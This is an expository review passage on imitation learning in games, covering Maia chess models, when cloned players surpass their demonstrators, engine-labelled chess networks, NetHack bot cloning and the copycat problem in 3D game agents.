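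*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, the most accurate of the Maia models. It learns one vector for a rating of 0 and another for 5000, and represents every rating in between as a mixture of the two. A 1500 player, for example, is 70% of the first vector and 30% of the second. On 884,049 positions from Lichess games, Maia-3 predicted the human's move 57.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia networks. The previous best model, Allie, reached 55.9%, but it has more than four times as many parameters and searches through possible continuations.

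Maia-3 also takes the seven previous positions as input. This history improved its predictions substantially, even though the current position in principle contains almost everything needed to find the best move. Monroe and colleagues suggest that earlier moves reveal a player's plans and weaknesses. Extending the history to 31 positions gave no significant further gain.

Even a perfect model of human play would have a move-matching accuracy well below 100%, because players with the same rating choose different moves in the same position. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the measure for ignoring this variation. If 51% of players choose one move and 49% another, a model that gives the more popular move a probability of 0.51 gets the same accuracy as one that gives it 0.99, although only the first model has the right probabilities.

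Researchers have also modelled individual players. According to *Matilda* (2026), training Maia further on one person's games improves its accuracy in predicting that person's moves by 4 to 5 percentage points, but this takes at least 5,000 games and does not work with 1,000. A later system, Maia4All, needs only about 20 games because it first learns from prototype players with around 2,500 games each, then uses the new player's games only to match them to those prototypes.

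When Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting, it may not have represented the threat, or it may have represented the threat and predicted that a weak player would miss it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest setting but plays the best move at higher ones. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat. The probes were about 96% accurate, and this hardly changed with the rating setting.

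Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which converts the activations into moves. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8% on positions held out of training. A final layer trained only on activations from the highest setting kept most of the improvement at lower settings. So even when Maia-2 is imitating a beginner, it carries most of the information it needs to find these moves. Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 already solves at higher settings, so the 82.8% doesn't measure its general strength.

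### How a copy can beat every player it learned from

Playing better than everyone in the training games is different from restoring a network's best play. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses its title word for playing better than the training games, and works out when this can happen.

Suppose k players contribute equally to the training data, and player i chooses move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y | x). A perfectly trained clone learns their average:

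f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

Let r(x, y) be the value of move y in position x, and let R(f) be the average value of the moves that a player or model f chooses across a set of test positions. A model transcends the players it was trained on if its R is higher than the highest R(fᵢ) among those players.

A clone that chooses moves in exactly the proportions it learned cannot do this. Its expected value is just the average of the players' values, and an average is never higher than the largest number in it:

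R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

The clone can do better if it favours the moves it considers most likely. The usual way to arrange this is to lower the sampling temperature τ, which replaces each probability p(y) with

p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the moves. At τ = 1 nothing changes. As τ approaches zero, the clone always picks the most likely move, which amounts to taking a vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the winner of this vote is better on average than the best player, then every sufficiently low temperature gives transcendence. If it isn't, no range of temperatures reaching down to zero will.

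Suppose the pooled players choose the good move 40% of the time and each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A temperature of 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power, so the good move outweighs each bad one by 4¹⁰, about a million to one, and the clone chooses it more than 99.99% of the time. If the best player in the pool finds the good move 70% of the time, the clone is much better than that player at this temperature, though it is worse at temperature 1, where it chooses the good move only 40% of the time.

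Now suppose that 60% of the pooled choices are the same mistake, 30% are the good move, and two other bad moves get 5% each. The mistake then wins the vote, so lowering the temperature makes the clone play worse.

| Temperature | Good move chosen, mistakes differ | Good move chosen, most share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 99.9994% | 0.1% |

Zhang and colleagues' proof uses a slightly different formula from the usual one. It exponentiates the probabilities instead of their logarithms, which favours the most likely move less strongly and would give 77% instead of 99.9994% in the first example. The theorem holds for both formulas, because in both the chance of choosing the most likely move approaches 100% as the temperature falls to zero.

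A clone can also outplay its training players when they are good at different phases of the game. Suppose one player is perfect in openings and moves at random in endgames, while another does the reverse. If there are 30 legal moves and one is best, that move gets about 52% of the pooled probability in both phases, and every other move gets less than 2%. A clone at low temperature would play both phases perfectly. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a clone can outplay a single training player if that player's mistakes are random. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that a bot makes every time.

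### The effect of the rating cap

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three networks, each with 50 million parameters, on the text of Lichess games. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and the third on games by players up to 1500. The researchers gave the networks no ratings. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish at three strengths, which the researchers had calibrated to Lichess's rating scale.

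At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from relatively few positions. Zhang and colleagues compared the moves that the 1000 network made at a temperature of 0.001 with those it would have made in the same positions at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. The network still missed the best move most of the time, but it made fewer of the blunders that can decide a game between weak players.

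Zhang and colleagues suggest that the effect disappears at 1500 because the players' mistakes become less varied. A 1000 player may be much like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in understanding, which averaging cannot supply. They measured how varied the players' choices were in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found that variety fell as the cap rose. But most middlegame positions occur only once, so this measurement mainly covers openings and endgames.

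The experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that a network of this size, working only from a list of moves, can't play much better than 1500 whatever its training data. The networks trained on games capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about that level. The larger of Karvonen's two networks, which was the same size as these and learned from stronger players, reached roughly 1400 on a different scale. Training much larger networks on the games capped at 1500 would help distinguish the two explanations.

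### Other ways to surpass the demonstrators

The proof that a clone can't win at temperature 1 assumes that every player contributes equally to every position. Real players don't, because they tend to play the openings they know. Suppose Anna finds the good move 80% of the time in the Sicilian Defence and 30% of the time in the French, while Ben does the reverse. Anna supplies 90% of the Sicilian positions in the log, and Ben supplies 90% of the French ones. In either opening, the clone plays the good move with the pooled probability, which is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75%. Anna and Ben each find it only 55% of the time across an equal number of positions from each opening, so the clone beats them both without lowering the temperature.

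Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They proved that, with two experts, it works only if the better expert on a topic generally contributes more data about it. It can work even when most non-experts share a misconception, as long as they seldom write about the subject.

Researchers also tested whether a model can outperform the experts it learns from by using language models and invented facts instead of chess. When each simulated expert knew at most 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about those, a model trained on text from enough experts answered almost perfectly. In a test of averaging, 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right and made different errors on the rest, and the model trained on their text answered correctly more than 80% of the time.

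Combining two experts' knowledge to answer a question that neither could answer alone was much harder. The model got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it could write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. A chess model trained to imitate players would need something like this ability to invent a plan that none of those players knew, and Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence of this ability.

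A network can also outperform its demonstrators by practising. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes ILDE, a method that combines imitation with exploration in the game itself. On six Atari games, ILDE averaged 5.33 times the expert's score, ranging from 1.13 times in StarGunner to 11.30 times in Q*bert. Because ILDE needs access to the game, these results are weak evidence of what a network can learn from a finished log.

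### Labels from an engine instead of a player

Better labels can improve a model's play more than averaging can. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and discarded the moves people had played. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion labels for about 530 million positions.

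The Google DeepMind researchers trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict these estimates. To play, it scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without searching through later moves. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against bots, its rating was 2299, below the 2713 of the version of Stockfish that supplied its fairly consistent labels.

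Ruoss and colleagues also used smaller networks to compare three kinds of label. One network predicted the value of each move, another predicted the value of each position, and the third, a clone, predicted Stockfish's best move. The last two columns give each network's rating lead over the clone, first when all three were trained on the same games and then when they were trained on the same number of labelled examples.

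| What the network predicts | Puzzles solved | Lead, same games | Lead, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 492 | 252 |
| Value of each position | 77.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Best move (behaviour cloning) | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

When trained on equal numbers of examples, the two value networks were about equally strong, so move values had outperformed position values because they provided about 30 times as many labels. Both networks were still more than 250 Elo points stronger than the clone, enough to score about 81% against it.

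The best-move label identifies one move but doesn't show whether the others lose at once or are nearly as good. Naming one of 30 moves gives at most 4.9 bits of information, while sorting all 30 into 128 levels of value, as the largest network was trained to do, can give up to 210 bits. Stockfish also labels moves that no sensible player would make, which fills in the empty rows in the lamp and lever example.

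Some of the lead may also come from how the networks choose their moves. The clone chooses from the current position alone, while the network that values positions scores every position it could reach with one legal move. The real rules of chess generate those positions, so this network is in effect looking one move ahead.

The move-value network also shows that a network can fail to learn what its labels leave out. Stockfish never scored illegal moves, so nothing in training discouraged them. When Ruoss and colleagues let this network choose from all 1,968 possible move symbols, it chose a legal move in at most 10.5% of positions, depending on the test set, compared with at least 99.5% for the weaker clone. This flaw doesn't affect normal play, because the program offers the network only legal moves.

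Variety in the positions also mattered. Ruoss and colleagues normally included each position once. When they sampled positions as often as they occur in real games, with common openings repeated many times, the share of puzzles solved fell from 83.3% to 49.9%.

### Unfamiliar positions and different rules

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a 270-million-parameter network on boards unlike its training data. The network was trained to predict Stockfish's best move. It received the board position as input, so it did not have to track the pieces. The researchers removed all training positions that can arise only after a pawn has been promoted, such as those with three white queens.

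| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one type than a player starts with | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network's knowledge of how pieces move carried over to boards it had never seen, but its ability to choose good moves carried over less well. The low agreement on starting positions is partly misleading, because many opening moves are about equally good, and the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time. On the boards crowded with knights, its move was in the top ten only 13.8% of the time.

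Full games gave a similar result. In a tournament against five weak settings of Stockfish, the network came third of six at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in shuffled order. It came last at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. It still made legal moves 96% of the time in Horde and won 107 of 500 games.

The model's rating against opponents on Lichess was 1571 at Chess960, about the same as its 1550 at ordinary chess, but only 1178 at Horde. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players, like the model, lose the benefit of memorised openings in Chess960, whereas Stockfish calculates its moves as usual.

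Maia also seems to keep imitating human habits in unusual positions. In *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), researchers paired it with Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine that learned by playing itself, and chose at random between their recommended moves. This took Maia into positions it would not normally reach. It still showed most of the human biases the researchers examined, although it was no more reluctant than Leela to move pieces backwards.

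Predicting moves is harder for a network that is given only the list of moves, because it must also work out where the pieces are. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 such networks and played against them with legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. Every network could be made to play an illegal move. In the strongest attack, the opponent chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to any single illegal reply. This attack succeeded 97% of the time against a network trained on 10 million random games.

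Their results also complicate the finding from Othello and the taxi routes that networks learn the rules better from random data. Against an opponent that moved at random, the network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67% of games. A network trained on 16 million human games did so in 11%, and one trained on 8 million engine games in 15%. Part of the reason may be that networks trained on competent play can checkmate a random opponent quickly, which leaves fewer turns for an illegal move. The rate of illegal moves therefore depends on playing strength as well as knowledge of the rules.

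Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that in most of their networks, the board recovered by a probe does not causally affect the choice of moves. One of their attacks steered games towards positions where the probe misread the board. If the network relied on that board, the attack should have caused many illegal moves, but against the networks trained on random games, it usually caused them less often than playing random moves did.

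The two studies looked at different layers, which probably explains why this seems to contradict Karvonen's successful edits. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer. When Karvonen edited only the last layer of the smaller network, 42.5% of its moves were legal on the altered board, hardly more than the 41% without any edit. Editing only layer 5 raised this to 85.5%. By the last layer, the network has probably finished using its representation of the board to choose a move, so a probe there can detect a representation that no longer affects the choice.

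## NetHack: how far copying a bot gets

NetHack is a single-player game, first released in 1987, in which a character explores a dungeon of more than 50 levels to find an amulet deep inside and carry it back to the surface. The screen shows everything as coloured text, in 24 rows and 80 columns. Every game has a new dungeon, and the player sees only what the character has discovered. If the character dies, the player has to start again from nothing. A winning game can last hundreds of thousands of steps, and people may need years of practice before they win one.

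Some of the chess networks beat the players they learned from because those players made different mistakes, which averaging removed. In NetHack, researchers have mostly cloned a single program, so averaging can remove far fewer mistakes. The clones described below all play much worse than that program.

### The bot and its games

The program, AutoAscend, won the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Its median score was about 5,300, as Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) report in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*. This was nearly three times the median of the best entry that used a neural network, but only just above what NetHack players consider a beginner's score. People who win the game score about 7 million on average. An earlier bot, BotHack, won an older version of NetHack, but according to *LuckyMera* (2023) it relied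 mostly on an exploit that no longer works.

AutoAscend is a hand-written program with no neural network. It has separate strategies for tasks such as exploring, fighting and finding food, and rules for when one strategy should interrupt another. The bot switches from exploring to fighting if a monster appears, and it switches to emergency healing if its health gets too low. It also keeps a record of every level it has visited, including where the stairs lead, how often it has searched each square and how old the corpses are. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), its overall plan is to stay on the first dungeon level until the character reaches experience level 8, then descend quickly.

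A log of the bot's games shows the screen and the keys it pressed, but not its records or its current strategy. The meaning of a key also depends on the situation. To throw a dagger, the bot presses "t", then a letter for the dagger, then a letter for the direction, and each of these keys has other uses elsewhere in the game. A clone has to infer the bot's goals from the screens and keys.

Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues (2022) released the NetHack Learning Dataset in *Dungeons and Data*. It combines a large collection of these games with games that people played on a public server between 2009 and 2020.

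| | Bot games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 109,545 | 1,511,228 |
| Players | 1 | 48,454 |
| Recorded steps | 3.5 billion | 9.9 billion |
| Includes the keys pressed | Yes | No |
| Median steps per game | 28,181 | 1,724 |
| Mean score | 10,105 | 127,218 |
| Median score | 5,422 | 836 |

The human games cover far more of NetHack, including about 22,000 wins, but behaviour cloning requires the players' keypresses, which the recordings lack. Hambro and colleagues tried to infer them with an inverse dynamics model trained on random play, which reaches very little of the game. A clone trained on the human games with these inferred keys scored only 5.4 points. A clone trained on the bot's games, where the keys were recorded, scored 554, about 5% of the bot's own average.

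### Larger networks and more games

In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023), Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues tested how much of this gap came from too little data and too small a network. They ran AutoAscend longer to extend its log to 55 billion steps, and trained transformers of ten sizes, from 200,000 to 200 million parameters.

With a fixed amount of computing, a larger network has to train on fewer examples. A very small network can't imitate the bot well, while a very large one sees too little of its play, so the lowest loss comes at some size in between. The researchers found this best size for a range of computing budgets, then fitted curves to show how it changes. If C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the best number of parameters N and the best number of examples D follow

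N ∝ C^0.61 and D ∝ C^0.39

With ten times as much computing, the network should therefore be about 4 times larger and train on about 2.5 times as many examples. Each network also played at least 500 games. For the highest score, the exponents were 0.51 for network size and 0.49 for the number of examples, so both should increase about threefold. A second way of fitting the scores gave 0.605 and 0.395, so the best split is uncertain.

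The lowest loss L and the highest score R at each budget fit the formulas

L = a · C^(−g) + b

R = 1 / (c · C^(−h) + d)

where the other letters are positive constants estimated from the results. As C grows, the terms containing it shrink towards zero, so the loss approaches b and the score approaches 1/d. The score therefore has a ceiling that no amount of extra computing can raise, if the formula continues to hold. For NetHack, Tuyls and colleagues found that the curve levels off well below AutoAscend's score. They ran the same kind of experiment on eight Atari games, and in seven of them the clones reached the demonstrator's score.

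To test the formulas, the researchers predicted the best network sizes for 40 billion and 55 billion examples and trained those networks. The loss matched the prediction almost exactly, and the scores were slightly higher than predicted. The extrapolation was fairly short, since the new runs used between 1.5 and 7 times as much compute as the largest original experiment, at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per example.

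Longer extrapolations are much less reliable. The researchers also fitted curves for reinforcement learning, in which a network plays the game itself and training favours whatever raises its score. One fitting method implied that a network would need 4.4 billion parameters to match the average human score, and the other implied 67 billion.

The best clone scored 7,784 when playing a human monk, one of the easier characters. AutoAscend averages 17,274 with the same character, so the clone reached 45% of the bot's score. The previous best result from a fixed log was 4,504, by a network that started from a pretrained language model. Scores for monks aren't comparable with scores averaged over all characters. In *Katakomba* (2023), a benchmark that sorts recorded games by character, the median score is 11,356 for human monks and 2,043 for human healers.

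### Recording which strategy the bot was using

In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) tested whether a clone would do better if the log also included the bot's strategy. They added about a dozen lines to AutoAscend's code to record which of its 11 strategies produced each key press, then generated a new dataset about the same size as the original.

Their simplest clone was an LSTM, a network that carries a running summary of the game from step to step. In the version with strategy labels, one part of the network predicts the bot's current strategy, and this prediction selects a smaller network that chooses which key to press. The labels are available only in training, so the clone has to infer the strategy during a game. The researchers also tested a transformer that received the last 64 steps and an LSTM's summary of the whole game.

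They trained each network for 48 hours on a single graphics processor and repeated every experiment six times. The table gives mean scores across all characters, first for cloning alone and then for cloning combined with reinforcement learning.

| Network | Strategy labels | Cloning | Cloning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | 658 | 1,204 |
| LSTM | Yes | 931 | 1,551 |
| Transformer with LSTM | No | 1,318 | 1,326 |
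| Transformer with LSTM | Yes | 1,151 | 1,346 |

AutoAscend scored 8,556 in the same test.

With cloning alone, the labels raised the LSTM's score by about 40%. Enlarging the output network without adding labels gave no improvement, so the gain didn't come just from the labelled version's extra parameters. But the labels lowered the transformer's score by 13%. Piterbarg and colleagues think the effects differed because the LSTM was underfitting, meaning it had not learned the training data well, while the transformer was overfitting. The transformer's score in live play peaked early in training and then fell, even though its loss kept improving.

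Increasing the transformer from 51 million to 99 million parameters also made it play worse. Training on more games helped, but the gains shrank, and the average score levelled off at around 1,000 with 100,000 games. The researchers concluded that more demonstrations alone would not be enough to match AutoAscend.

The results of Tuyls and colleagues suggest that some of this plateau came from the experimental set-up. Playing a human monk, their best clone scored almost four times as much as Piterbarg and colleagues' transformer, which scored 1,974. Tuyls and colleagues trained for longer on faster hardware, gave the network a much longer history, and added information about the items the character was carrying. Because they changed all of these at once, the comparison doesn't show which change mattered most. But their curve also levels off below the bot's score, so both studies indicate that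 scaling this kind of cloning is unlikely to close the gap by itself.

### Why the clone plays worse than the bot

The bot's memory is probably part of the explanation. For example, AutoAscend prays when its character is fainting from hunger, but not within 500 turns of its last prayer. At the typical rate in its recorded games, 500 turns take about 700 key presses. A network that is given only the last 64 steps can't determine whether the bot has prayed too recently, unless something else carries that information forward.

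Tuyls and colleagues found that lengthening the history up to 4,096 steps reduced the loss considerably, but lengthening it further made little difference. Adding the character's inventory, which AutoAscend uses, also reduced the loss. Piterbarg and colleagues found that the transformer's score fell sharply when they removed the LSTM that summarised the earlier game.

These experiments show that the clone needs memory and that missing information makes the bot harder to predict. They don't show that missing information causes the ceiling on the score, because the tests of history length and inventory measured only loss. The Atari results are consistent with missing information being the cause, since an Atari screen shows nearly everything the player needs. But the Atari demonstrators were also neural networks much like their clones, so the clones could represent them well, which is one of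 the conditions for the favourable result of Foster and colleagues. A transformer may be unable to represent AutoAscend's code exactly, even with the same information. Giving a clone the bot's internal records as an extra input would help separate these explanations.

There is weaker evidence that the clone lags because it can't see the bot's strategy. If this were the main problem, strategy labels should have helped both kinds of network, but they helped only the LSTM, which still reached only 11% of the bot's score with cloning alone. The 11 labels are quite coarse, though, because AutoAscend's strategies call on smaller routines, which can call on others in turn. Piterbarg and colleagues suggest that more detailed labels might help further, but they did not test this.

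The length of the games could also matter a lot. If a clone chose a different key from the bot once in 1,000 steps, it would do so about 28 times in a game of typical length, and its errors could compound. Reinforcement learning raised the unlabelled LSTM's score by 83% but barely improved the unlabelled transformer's. The researchers interpret the LSTM's gain as better error correction, but reinforcement learning rewards any way of scoring more points, so the gain doesn't show that the network learned to recover from mistakes.

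DAgger, which neither team tried, would be a more direct test. AutoAscend is a program, so it could correct the clone at every step, although it would have to follow the whole game to keep its records up to date.

Finally, a few rare situations may decide most games while barely affecting the average loss. Suppose one step in 1,000 is an emergency, and a clone that otherwise predicts the bot perfectly guesses at random among NetHack's 121 actions in each one. Its loss on those steps would be 4.8, but its average loss would rise by only 0.005, even though the clone could die in the first emergency.

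The clones' games only partly support this idea. Most ended on the first level, which the bot's log covers extensively, so a lack of examples from deeper levels can't be the main problem. The best clone of each type survived 5,400 to 7,600 turns on average, compared with 19,600 for AutoAscend. Piterbarg and colleagues suggest that the clones had not mastered the bot's basic behaviour on the first level. Brief emergencies there could still explain why the clones died sooner. Measuring their accuracy separately when the character is starving or badly hurt would help test this.

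### NetHack agents in 2025 and 2026

Training networks on the bot's games and then improving them through reinforcement learning has narrowed the gap. A network trained this way scored 10,588 with a human monk, the highest score that Tuyls and colleagues list for a neural network and 61% of AutoAscend's average.

Matching AutoAscend would still leave an agent a long way from winning. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, published in ICLR Blogposts, reports that no method has made significant progress towards completing the game. It attributes this partly to the standard software for connecting agents to NetHack. For instance, many agents can't see the menus they open, so a key they press to move may select an item instead. Fixing this and several similar problems gave a modest improvement.

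They also criticise using game score to measure progress. New monsters keep appearing on the easy levels, so an agent can stay there and collect points indefinitely by killing them. Skilled human players often avoid killing monsters, because a more experienced character attracts more dangerous ones.

BALROG, a set of game-based tests for language models, has an alternative measure. It uses the human games in the NetHack Learning Dataset to estimate how close a player at a given dungeon level and experience level is to winning, from 0% at the start to 100% for a win. In early results on BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page, OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest among language models, with 1.57%.

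*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on NetHack without training them on the game. The models either chose individual game commands or called ready-made routines for tasks such as exploring a level or fighting a monster. The routines raised average progress from 0.69% to 1.98%. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with the routines and 3% without them.

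This is better evidence that NetHack agents benefit from a hierarchy of routines. The software tracked the inventory and the explored map in both conditions, so missing records can't explain the difference, although the routines may have made better use of them. But the experiment doesn't show that strategy labels would help a clone as much. A label only names what the bot is doing, and the clone still has to learn to do it one key at a time, whereas the language models could rely on code that already worked.

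Even with the routines, GPT-5 was still far from winning. It dates from August 2025, so newer models may do better.

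## Many 3D games: whether more data stops a model copying its own last action

The NetHack clones may have played badly partly because they lacked information that the bot had. But extra information can also make a clone play worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from video of a human driver. The video shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for many frames, so the network can predict it well by checking whether the light is already on. When the network drives the car itself, it doesn't brake until the light comes on, which happens only when it brakes. A second network, trained on the same video with the dashboard covered, has to learn from the road and drives well.

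De Haan and colleagues tested this in Atari games by drawing a symbol on the screen for the demonstrator's previous action. In Pong, a network trained with the symbol predicted held-out actions better than one trained on the ordinary screen, but it scored fewer points when it played. Adding demonstrations did not reliably fix this. In Pong and two simple control tasks, networks that weren't given the previous action approached the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Networks that were given it needed many more demonstrations to score as well, or never did.

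They also cite an earlier experiment on driving in Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, but it covered about half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions.

A network that sees its own past actions can learn to predict the next action by copying the last one. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Their example is a driver waiting at a red light. Copying the driver's previous action gives the right answer on every frame except the one where the light has turned green and the driver pulls away, so a network that only copies would stay stopped at the light.

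Wen and colleagues expect a network to copy its last action when successive actions are strongly correlated and it can easily work out the past actions. In six simulated robot tasks, they gave clones the last two frames and measured how well the previous nine actions predicted the next one. The clones' actions were more predictable than the expert's in every task, and the more predictable clones tended to perform worse. In a running task, some clones never started to move.

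Models are particularly prone to copying at high frame rates. Suppose players who are holding a key in one frame still hold it in the next 98% of the time. A network that learned only this would hold each key for 50 frames on average, or 2.5 seconds at 20 frames a second. Its key presses would last about as long as a human's, but it would release them at moments unrelated to what was on the screen.

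### Taking its own action as evidence

A better network could in principle avoid the copycat problem, because the traffic light visibly changes. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem that affects even a perfect predictor.

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and the log records which box the expert opened and what was inside. A network trained on this log correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. If the network then chooses a box itself, it has to guess, so its chance of finding the prize is one half. But it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picks, because in its training data opening a box was always followed by a prize.

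The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was, because the expert knew. The network's own choice is not. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o what follows, the right inference after watching an expert is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

After the network's own action, it should leave out the middle factor:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) means that someone set the action without knowing θ.

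Leaving that factor in can make a network repeat its own actions. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, playing each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the network tries machine 3 at random and wins nothing. Its estimate of the chance that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If the network treats its own choice as the expert's, the estimate rises to 33%, and the network becomes more likely to choose machine 3 again. In one simulated run, the network played a bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times.

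More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the network's predictions about the expert are already correct. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) argue that larger networks don't help either. They proved that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes the problem in the limit, and found improvements in small simulated games.

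How much this matters depends on what the demonstrators knew that the network can't observe. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when the observations reveal nearly everything relevant. A player in a 3D game sees roughly what the network sees, but may also hear footsteps or remember where a door leads. Suppose players usually run down a dark corridor only when they remember that it leads to the exit. A network that enters the corridor by chance may then keep running as though it led to the exit, even if it is a dead end. Even a network that has learned the players' habits perfectly would do this, although it looks like copying the last action.

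### Hiding past actions and correcting mistakes

The simplest way to stop a model copying its last action is to hide its past actions from it. Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) report in *Pixels to Play* that an early model for playing 3D games had good offline scores but played poorly until they hid its past actions.

Hiding previous actions from the model can remove information it needs. In Need for Speed, players may shift into gear at any point during the countdown before a race, and become more likely to do so as it goes on. The model could not learn this pattern without seeing whether it had already shifted. Hiding previous actions is also an incomplete remedy, because consecutive frames often reveal which keys the player was pressing. Wen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to recover the previous action from the model's internal features, and trained the model to make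 this difficult. They let the model keep whatever information the previous action shared with the next one, since it needs that to predict well.

Another approach is to play the game to find out which inputs the network should ignore. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets and kept those that scored well. This requires access to the game. In two simple control tasks, it took tens of games.

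Human corrections address both copying and the problem described by Ortega and colleagues. If a person takes over when a clone is walking into a wall, the new data contain the clone's own actions followed by the person's. Repeating the last action would be wrong at that moment, and the clone's earlier actions are not evidence of what an expert knew. Ortega and colleagues' solution, like DAgger, needs an expert available during training.

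### One model for more than 40 games

By January 2026, Yue and colleagues were again giving their model its past actions as input. They argue that larger networks and more data make copying much less of a problem. They trained their new model, Pixels2Play, on the 8,300 hours of human play described earlier, from more than 40 games, including DOOM, Quake, Minecraft and several Need for Speed titles. They trained versions with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters.

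The model receives a frame twenty times a second, shrunk to 192 by 192 pixels, along with up to 200 steps (ten seconds) of history, including the actions taken. A large transformer condenses these inputs into a single vector, and a smaller network called the action decoder turns the vector into up to four key presses, a mouse movement and mouse clicks. During training, the model's input includes the player's earlier actions but not the one it has to predict.

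Yue and colleagues put past actions back into the model's input because the model then behaved more like a person. It would hold a direction for several seconds or pause briefly, whereas a version that wasn't given its past actions acted almost continuously. So some dependence on past actions is desirable, and the difficulty is getting the model to change what it is doing when events on screen require it.

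They saw pronounced copying when they had little data and no action decoder, and substantially less after they added the decoder and more data. This doesn't show how much each change contributed, so they also ran more controlled tests.

### The toy brake problem

The first test was a simplified version of the brake-light example. At each step, a small network receives two yes-or-no inputs, whether there is an obstacle and whether the brake light is on from the previous step, along with three random numbers it should ignore. The demonstrator brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. Obstacles stay for several steps, so the brake light also predicts braking well.

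Suppose each obstacle lasts 20 steps, followed by 20 clear steps. The light and the obstacle then agree on 38 of every 40 steps. They disagree when an obstacle has just appeared and the light is still off, and when it has just gone and the light is still on. Yue and colleagues measure what the network has learned by comparing its behaviour in these two situations:

c = log p(brake | obstacle, no light) − log p(brake | light, no obstacle)

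A network that brakes with probability 0.99 in the first situation and 0.01 in the second has c = 4.6. A network that mostly copies its last action might brake with probabilities 0.05 and 0.95, which gives c = −2.9. A perfect policy never brakes for the light alone, so its c is infinite.

Networks with more layers learned more quickly to respond to the obstacle, and every nonlinear network learned to do so approximately. More training helps because this log, unlike the lamp and lever log, contains both kinds of disagreement.

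A linear network made no progress, even though it can easily represent the right policy with a large positive weight on the obstacle, no weight on the light, and a negative constant so that it doesn't brake by default. The failure therefore comes from training. On the 38 steps where the two inputs agree, training changes both weights by the same amount. Only the other two steps change them differently, so the network can get good at copying its last action long before it learns to ignore the light.

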